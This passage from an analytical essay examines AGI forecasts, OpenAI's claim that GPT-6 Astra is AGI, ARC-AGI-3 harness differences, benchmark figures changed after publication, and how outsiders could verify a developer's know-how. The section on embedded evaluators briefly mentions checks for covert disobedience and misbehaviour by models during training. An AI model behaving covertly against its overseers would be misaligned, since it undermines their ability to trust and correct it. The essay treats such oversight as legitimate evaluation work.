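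| Altman, June 2025 | "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | December 2026 | True in mathematics | Mathematicians, who can check the proofs |
| Altman, October 2025 | "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | September 2026 | Declared met | OpenAI |
| Altman, August 2026 | OpenAI will have an internal system that he would call AGI (paraphrase) | December 2026 | Open until the end of the month | Altman |

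These are well-known forecasts rather than a random sample, so a count of hits and misses would mean little. Altman's record in the table is better than his critics might expect. In 2021 he thought programs would take decades to make new scientific discoveries, which was too cautious about one of the most impressive achievements of 2026. Amodei's forecast about code was wrong as stated, but the change it described was real and rapid. Someone who believed it in March 2025 would have been less surprised by the following year than someone who ignored it.

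The successful predictions don't show whether either man knew how to achieve what he predicted. OpenAI could have extended a trend in test scores to predict that a model would prove something new in 2026. *The Gentle Singularity* says that 2027 "may see" robots that do tasks in the real world, a forecast that no outcome could contradict. Whether a forecast about how companies use AI comes true also depends on many people outside the laboratory, as with Altman's prediction about agents joining the workforce in 2025.

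The August 2026 forecast is the most important for OpenAI's claim to know-how. It is also the hardest to check, because outsiders could not test an internal system and Altman would decide whether to call it AGI. The forecast fits awkwardly with OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher for March 2028, a date the company repeated in September. An AI system that matches people at most cognitive work should be able to do most of an AI researcher's job, yet OpenAI expects its automated researcher up to 15 months later. Both dates could be right if Altman's AGI does most paid work but not research, but that system could not do what the argument from delegation requires.

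### How much a met milestone should count

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that OpenAI's present approach will produce an automated researcher able to find what is still missing for AGI. If OpenAI then announces that it has met a milestone on the way, the observer should multiply their odds of 0.25 (0.2/0.8) by how many times more likely the announcement is if the approach will succeed than if it won't.

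For example, OpenAI might have an 80% chance of meeting a hard milestone with an outside judge if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. An announcement that OpenAI met the milestone would then be four times as likely if the claim is true, so it would raise the odds of the claim from 0.25 to 1 and the probability from 20% to 50%.

Suppose OpenAI judges the same milestone itself and, in 70% of the cases where it falls short, finds a reading of the goal under which it succeeded. It would then announce success with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 94%, if the claim is true, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76%, if the claim is false.

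| Milestone | Announced if the claim is true | Announced if the claim is false | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, outside judge | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| Hard, judged by the developer | 94% | 76% | 1.24 | 24% |
| Easy, outside judge | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 23% |

A developer that grades itself on a vague goal can choose among several fair readings after it has seen the results. Even if it doesn't lie, this removes most of the result's value as evidence. Meeting an easy milestone provides just as little evidence, because a developer with the wrong approach would probably meet it too.

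Meeting five easy milestones would raise the probability to 37% if each were an independent test. They seldom are, since one good method for training programming agents could produce all five successes. A missed milestone would be much stronger evidence than a success. With these numbers, it lowers the probability to 6% in every row of the table, even when the developer itself admits the miss.

The research intern belongs somewhere near the middle row. It was a harder goal in October 2025 than it looks now, and OpenAI said that it might fail. But the definition was loose, and nobody outside the company judged the result. The March 2028 goal could count for far more if OpenAI specified its terms now: how long the projects must be, how often the system must finish them without help, and which outside scientists will choose the questions and judge the answers.

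## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and who could check it

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI had arrived. Earlier claims by the company's leaders were about systems nobody had built, so outsiders could only weigh the reasons given. Other organisations can test Astra, but their tests can't settle whether OpenAI knew beforehand how to build it or, if Astra falls short of AGI, whether OpenAI knows how to build AGI.

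### What Brockman said and what OpenAI declared

Brockman told reporters at the launch briefing, "I think we're there," according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). He left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified as AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) describes his claim as a personal belief.

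He also made weaker claims at the briefing. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and said "it might be about this model". Someone could accept this prediction without thinking Astra would pass a test for AGI today, because people often date an invention from an early version that barely worked.

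OpenAI itself did not call Astra AGI in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, which describes the model as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". In August, Altman had forecast that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, but Information Age reports that he had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, agreed with Brockman and wrote that "AGI has arrived", though his company sells chips to OpenAI.

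OpenAI has used two definitions of AGI, and Brockman does not specify which he means in his quoted remarks. Constantin gives the looser one, systems that are generally smarter than humans. The charter's definition is about economically valuable work. At the briefing Brockman stressed how quickly Astra could fill in forms and work through spreadsheets, so he probably still had in mind the uneven but broadly capable computer worker he had described in the spring.

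Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that "smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with what tools. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such failures would be consistent with Brockman's description of an uneven system, but they would mean Astra isn't AGI by Walsh's definition, which requires matching all human cognitive abilities.

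### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The result Brockman promoted came from ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the puzzles that o3 had attempted. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player sees a grid, chooses an action and sees what changes. In one game, the player must work out what the pieces do and what counts as winning while getting through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

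The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a system that wastes hundreds of moves scores badly even if it finishes. ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Every game is solvable by people, but not necessarily by every person. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average tester would score 48%.

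ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for six levels of reasoning effort, each with two harnesses. ARC Prize ran the tests on games it does not publish.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

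The harnesses differ in how much of Astra's earlier work they keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained the problem five weeks earlier, using the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move, ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and brief notes, so the model had to reconstruct its plan from them each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

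The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the history grows too long, the adapter summarises it, which OpenAI calls compaction, instead of cutting off the beginning. These two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to about a sixth.

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with no reasoning effort, far above its best result with the Standard harness. Memory therefore explains the gap much better than the amount of reasoning does. It may also explain why Astra scored lower with low effort than with none in the Standard harness. A model that reasons a little may leave its conclusions in the private text, which the harness then deletes.

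OpenAI argues that the higher score is more realistic because ChatGPT and Codex use the same settings, which it says do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and believes that a future AGI should succeed with it. Both arguments are good, but the Standard harness is better for comparing models, while OpenAI has the stronger case when the aim is to judge whether a system is AGI. People do not lose their train of thought between moves, and Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing a model together with its harness.

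However, comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that Astra used different settings. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web acknowledged that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison without that caveat. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

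Any OpenAI customer can use the adapter's features, which are documented, and other companies can write their own, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary software that rival developers cannot use. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, an older model than Astra, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, having previously scored 30.2%. If success at these games made a system AGI, Opus 5 in Nvidia's harness could be called AGI too.

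### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did well on efficiency. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This contradicted a forecast by ARC Prize, which designed the test, that people would still be more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

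The first half of the definition covers "any skill", but ARC-AGI-3 tests a narrow range. Its games have fixed rules, no chance and a definite end. When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It kept to that position, calling Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not AGI. Its judgement carries more weight because it set this limit before it knew which company would benefit.

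The games also provide little evidence about whether Astra can keep learning, the ability that Altman found missing from GPT-5. Astra remembers what it learns for the length of a game because the harness keeps the text, but its parameters don't change, and the test doesn't measure whether it plays better a month later. OpenAI has since added an experimental feature to Codex that lets Astra keep notes across long sessions and search earlier ones. The feature still doesn't change Astra's parameters, but it may be good enough for many jobs.

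### Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and the scores that changed

Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 87.8%. Greg Burnham of Epoch called Astra's result the "end of one era, start of another".

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of many models, found much less change. Astra scored 61 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several kinds of tests. That was about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and roughly five points behind Fable 5.1. OpenAI included these results in its own launch table, although Live Science writes that they contradict OpenAI's findings. The next day, Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index with one that uses harder tasks and more private ones, so the ranking was soon out of date.

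The separate tests behind the index are more informative. Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%. Its Elo rating rose by about 80 points on a test of long pieces of knowledge work, but fell by about the same amount on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. A drop of that size implies that judges would have preferred the older model's work in about 61% of comparisons. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra had got worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

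The results from Epoch and Artificial Analysis are consistent. Astra was a large advance in research mathematics and an uneven one in office work, so either set of results alone would give the wrong impression of how general the improvement was.

The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's listed hallucination rate on an internal OpenAI test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Fable 5.1's listed score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores for exploiting software flaws doubled, which made Astra's lead look smaller. OpenAI later said that the new figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

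Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call this "benchmaxxing", which means repeating a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that models, settings and grading often change in the last hours before a launch. The ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists to 99.9% in the published post, but this change has an innocent explanation. ARC Prize's table lists both scores, the first at maximum effort and the second at high effort, and OpenAI states that it reports the best score at any effort level.

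The reporting of the hallucination rate is harder to excuse. Reuel and Hardy found that the technical document released with Astra doesn't give the number of questions in the test. If the test had 50 questions, a drop from 4.2% to 2% could mean one fewer wrong answer. With 5,000 questions, it would mean 110 fewer, and OpenAI should be able to explain that improvement.

### Two definitions and two verdicts

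Whether Astra is "generally smarter than humans" depends mostly on how it compares with people on problems that take one sitting. It scored 96% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and nearly full marks on mathematics that most mathematicians couldn't do. It also learned unfamiliar games with fewer actions than most people need. No individual could match that range. The trivial failures Walsh describes would not refute the claim, because "generally" allows exceptions. A reasonable person could conclude that Astra meets this definition, but might then have to accept that several rival models do too.

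The charter requires high autonomy and better results than people at most paid work, and Astra's record on both is much weaker. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests multi-step professional work, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business tasks that involve several programs. OpenAI gives no human scores for these tests, so they do not prove that people would do better. But in October, a month after the launch, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four- to eight-hour research tasks without help, and people in those jobs routinely finish such tasks. The charter also doesn't exclude physical work, which Astra can't do.

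The verdicts differ because one definition is about solving problems and the other is about doing a job. Ben Goertzel, who worked on AGI when it was unfashionable, told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, but did it faster. That speed could help Astra meet the charter's definition, since employers pay for quick work. But the charter would also require a system that could work without him, and Goertzel was still choosing what to do and checking the result.

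Newer models have strengthened the case somewhat. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. If the versions of the test are comparable, that is about 64.5%. The same announcement reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 5.5 points lower, or 59%, which is almost the same as Astra's score in September. Anyone who called Astra AGI in September on the basis of this test should therefore have said the same of Claude Fable 5.2 by November.

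InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first public model that OpenAI rated "High" for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. That rating, which OpenAI made under its own safety framework, lends some support to the company's plan to delegate research to AI.

### How to check a machine's mathematics

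Mathematics is the field where outsiders have the best chance of checking what OpenAI's models have done. When it launched Astra, OpenAI published two results about gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240. Astra helped reduce it to 186. The other result improves a bound on unusually large gaps. One term in that bound had not changed for more than 80 years.

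OpenAI released the proofs, along with shortened versions of the model's reasoning and material to help with verification. Specialists can therefore check the proofs line by line for gaps, though this takes time and a long machine-written proof can be tedious to follow.

The alternative is a formal proof. A person or a model rewrites the argument in a language such as Lean, where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program checks every step. Once the proof passes, nobody needs to trust the model that wrote it. AlphaProof learned from this kind of checker.

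People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. For example, someone might write the result about small gaps between primes as "for every number N there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most 186". This is trivially true, because p and q could be the same prime, and the program would accept a one-line proof of it. An expert has to notice that the statement must also require p and q to be different. Experts also have to judge whether a result is new and whether it matters.

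A correct proof shows that the theorem is true, but not how good the model is at mathematics. OpenAI wrote that Astra "helped" with the result of 186, which could mean anything from supplying the central idea to doing a long calculation. The published proofs don't show how many other problems Astra tried without success. To measure its ability, outside mathematicians would have to choose the problems in advance, have the model work on them without help and count the failures. Even a very good result would be evidence only about mathematics. OpenAI had credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving long-standing open problems, and nobody at the company's launch events called that model AGI.

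### The end of Microsoft's AGI clause

For several years, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have had legal consequences. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in 2019, and its licence under the partnership covered only technology from before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a strong reason to dispute the claim.

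When OpenAI reorganised as a for-profit business in October 2025, it agreed with Microsoft that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. By then, a declaration would also have changed less between the two companies. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but WAM's *Microsoft, OpenAI rewrite partnership* (2026) reports that Microsoft's exclusive access would still have ended with AGI.

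The clause no longer has any effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports, from OpenAI's statement, that the companies announced new terms on 27 April 2026, which give Microsoft a non-exclusive licence until 2032 however far the technology advances. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft end in 2030 whether or not anyone builds AGI. Exame adds that the expert panel Fletcher and Khan describe no longer exists, and that OpenAI no longer has to announce that it has reached AGI. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported another revision in July, but the loss of exclusive access he describes was already part of the April deal.

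So Microsoft had nothing to lose from the opinion Brockman gave in September. That makes his opinion more credible in one respect, because OpenAI no longer gained contractual rights by declaring AGI. But it also meant that no wealthy and well-informed partner had a reason to challenge him. The panel would have needed a definition, evidence and a deadline. Without it, a company's president can announce AGI at a press briefing, and readers have to judge the claim themselves.

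### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have since let outside researchers work inside their companies. Their job is to evaluate safety, not to decide whether a model is AGI, but they have more access than any other outsiders.

Anthropic has gone further, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for each of the four organisations OpenAI chose.

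| Evaluator | What it may examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture | Its findings, with no company veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months, to look for covert disobedience | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, though not because a finding is unfavourable |
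| Transluce, at OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's tests of their behaviour, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR also works at OpenAI, where it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. It sets its own priorities within that run and can sample saved versions of the model and records of its attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that this work is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

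In September Altman promised evaluators the same access as employees, and thezvi concludes that OpenAI has not kept that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

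Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and argues that an investigation is not independent if the company being investigated chooses the terms. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.) The criticism is fair, but independence comes in degrees. A developer that decides what evaluators may examine can hide a great deal from them, but it cannot easily make them publish false statements about what they saw. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, so readers will at least know where information is missing.

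*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is normal practice for security flaws, but it would be a disadvantage when testing a claim about AGI, because the company could change the system or the claim before anyone learned that the original claim had failed.

Financial ties raise similar doubts. Anthropic is paying one evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business. In an open letter cited in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

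In September, the leading developers signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to independent external auditors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing its duty as accepting "independent assessments of our safety controls". An auditor could assess those controls perfectly without judging whether OpenAI has built AGI or knows how to. A model can be dangerous without being generally intelligent, and a developer can have excellent controls without knowing what its next model will do.

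### Confirming a score, a definition or know-how

A verifier can confirm a test score fairly cheaply. It needs tasks that the developer hasn't seen, access to the model and a record of the settings. ARC Prize did this for Astra, and its most expensive single run cost just under $50,000. ARC Prize did not need to know how OpenAI had trained the model.

Confirming that a system meets a definition takes longer, because somebody has to turn the definition into tasks and compare the system with people. Suppose a verifier draws 400 tasks at random from the paid work people do, weighted by pay, and Astra's successor outperforms professionals on 55% of them. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45/400), or about 4.9 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 50.1% and 59.9%, just enough for "most". With 100 tasks the margin would be 9.8 points, so the true figure could be below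 50%. Some of the tasks should last for months, since much valuable work does. The verifier would still need only the finished system and enough time, not trade secrets.

Neither check shows that a developer knows how to build a system it has not built. To establish that, the verifier has to judge the developer's plan using several kinds of evidence from inside the company.

A verifier would need predictions that the developer sealed before training. It should also make its own forecast by extending public trends, and compare the two. Suppose the developer names ten tasks that earlier models cannot do and gives its next model an 80% chance on each, while the public trend suggests 30%. If the model succeeds at eight, that result was 0.8⁸ × 0.2² / (0.3⁸ × 0.7²), or about 209, times more likely under the developer's forecast than under the trend. If it succeeds at only four, the result was about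 36 times more likely under the trend. Success on one task often goes with success on another, so the real evidence would be weaker in both cases. But a developer whose forecasts beat the trend for several models in a row, on tasks closer and closer to AGI, would have earned a good deal of trust.

The verifier would also need training records, including those of failed runs. These would show whether the company had followed its stated method or had fixed the model with an idea it had partway through training. They would also show whether the model had been trained on tasks like those in the test, which outsiders could not fully establish for o3. Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes model architecture, which is a sensible limit for a safety study. But a verifier checking whether a company knew how to build AGI could hardly accept that limit, because whatever earlier models lacked might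 be in the architecture.

Finally, a separate team should repeat the work from the written instructions. Axios reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. If a run of that size lasted 90 days and each chip cost $2 an hour (both figures are invented), it would cost $432 million. A run with a thousandth of the computing power would cost an affordable $432,000. It would show whether the instructions are complete and whether the small model performs as the developer predicts. It couldn't show whether abilities found only in the largest models will emerge when predicted, so at least one full-sized run would have to serve as a test, with the predictions sealed before it starts.

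Even with all this evidence, the verifier would have to find out, for each remaining problem, whether the company has a tested solution, a promising idea or only a hope. It would want to interview the people working on these problems without their managers in the room. Ulam had that kind of access and freedom when he checked Teller's calculations.

This would expose a developer to much more risk than a safety review. The verifier would learn the whole recipe, including the ideas that failed, which can save a rival months of work. An evaluator who later joined a competitor would take that knowledge along, and thieves would have one more organisation to target. If the recipe worked, a leak could also let people with no interest in controlling AGI build it. Anthropic and OpenAI have already fought for control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, Reuters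 reports, even though those evaluators were asking for far less than the full recipe.

Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. Evaluators could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, on machines they can't copy from, and agree not to work for a rival for a set period. OpenAI's programme already provides for a secure workplace and cooling-off periods. The evaluators could then keep the method secret and publish only answers to questions fixed in advance, such as how many of the sealed predictions came true and how many of the remaining problems have a tested solution. Readers would have to trust the evaluators, so it would help if two teams with different funders worked separately and published their answers on the same day.
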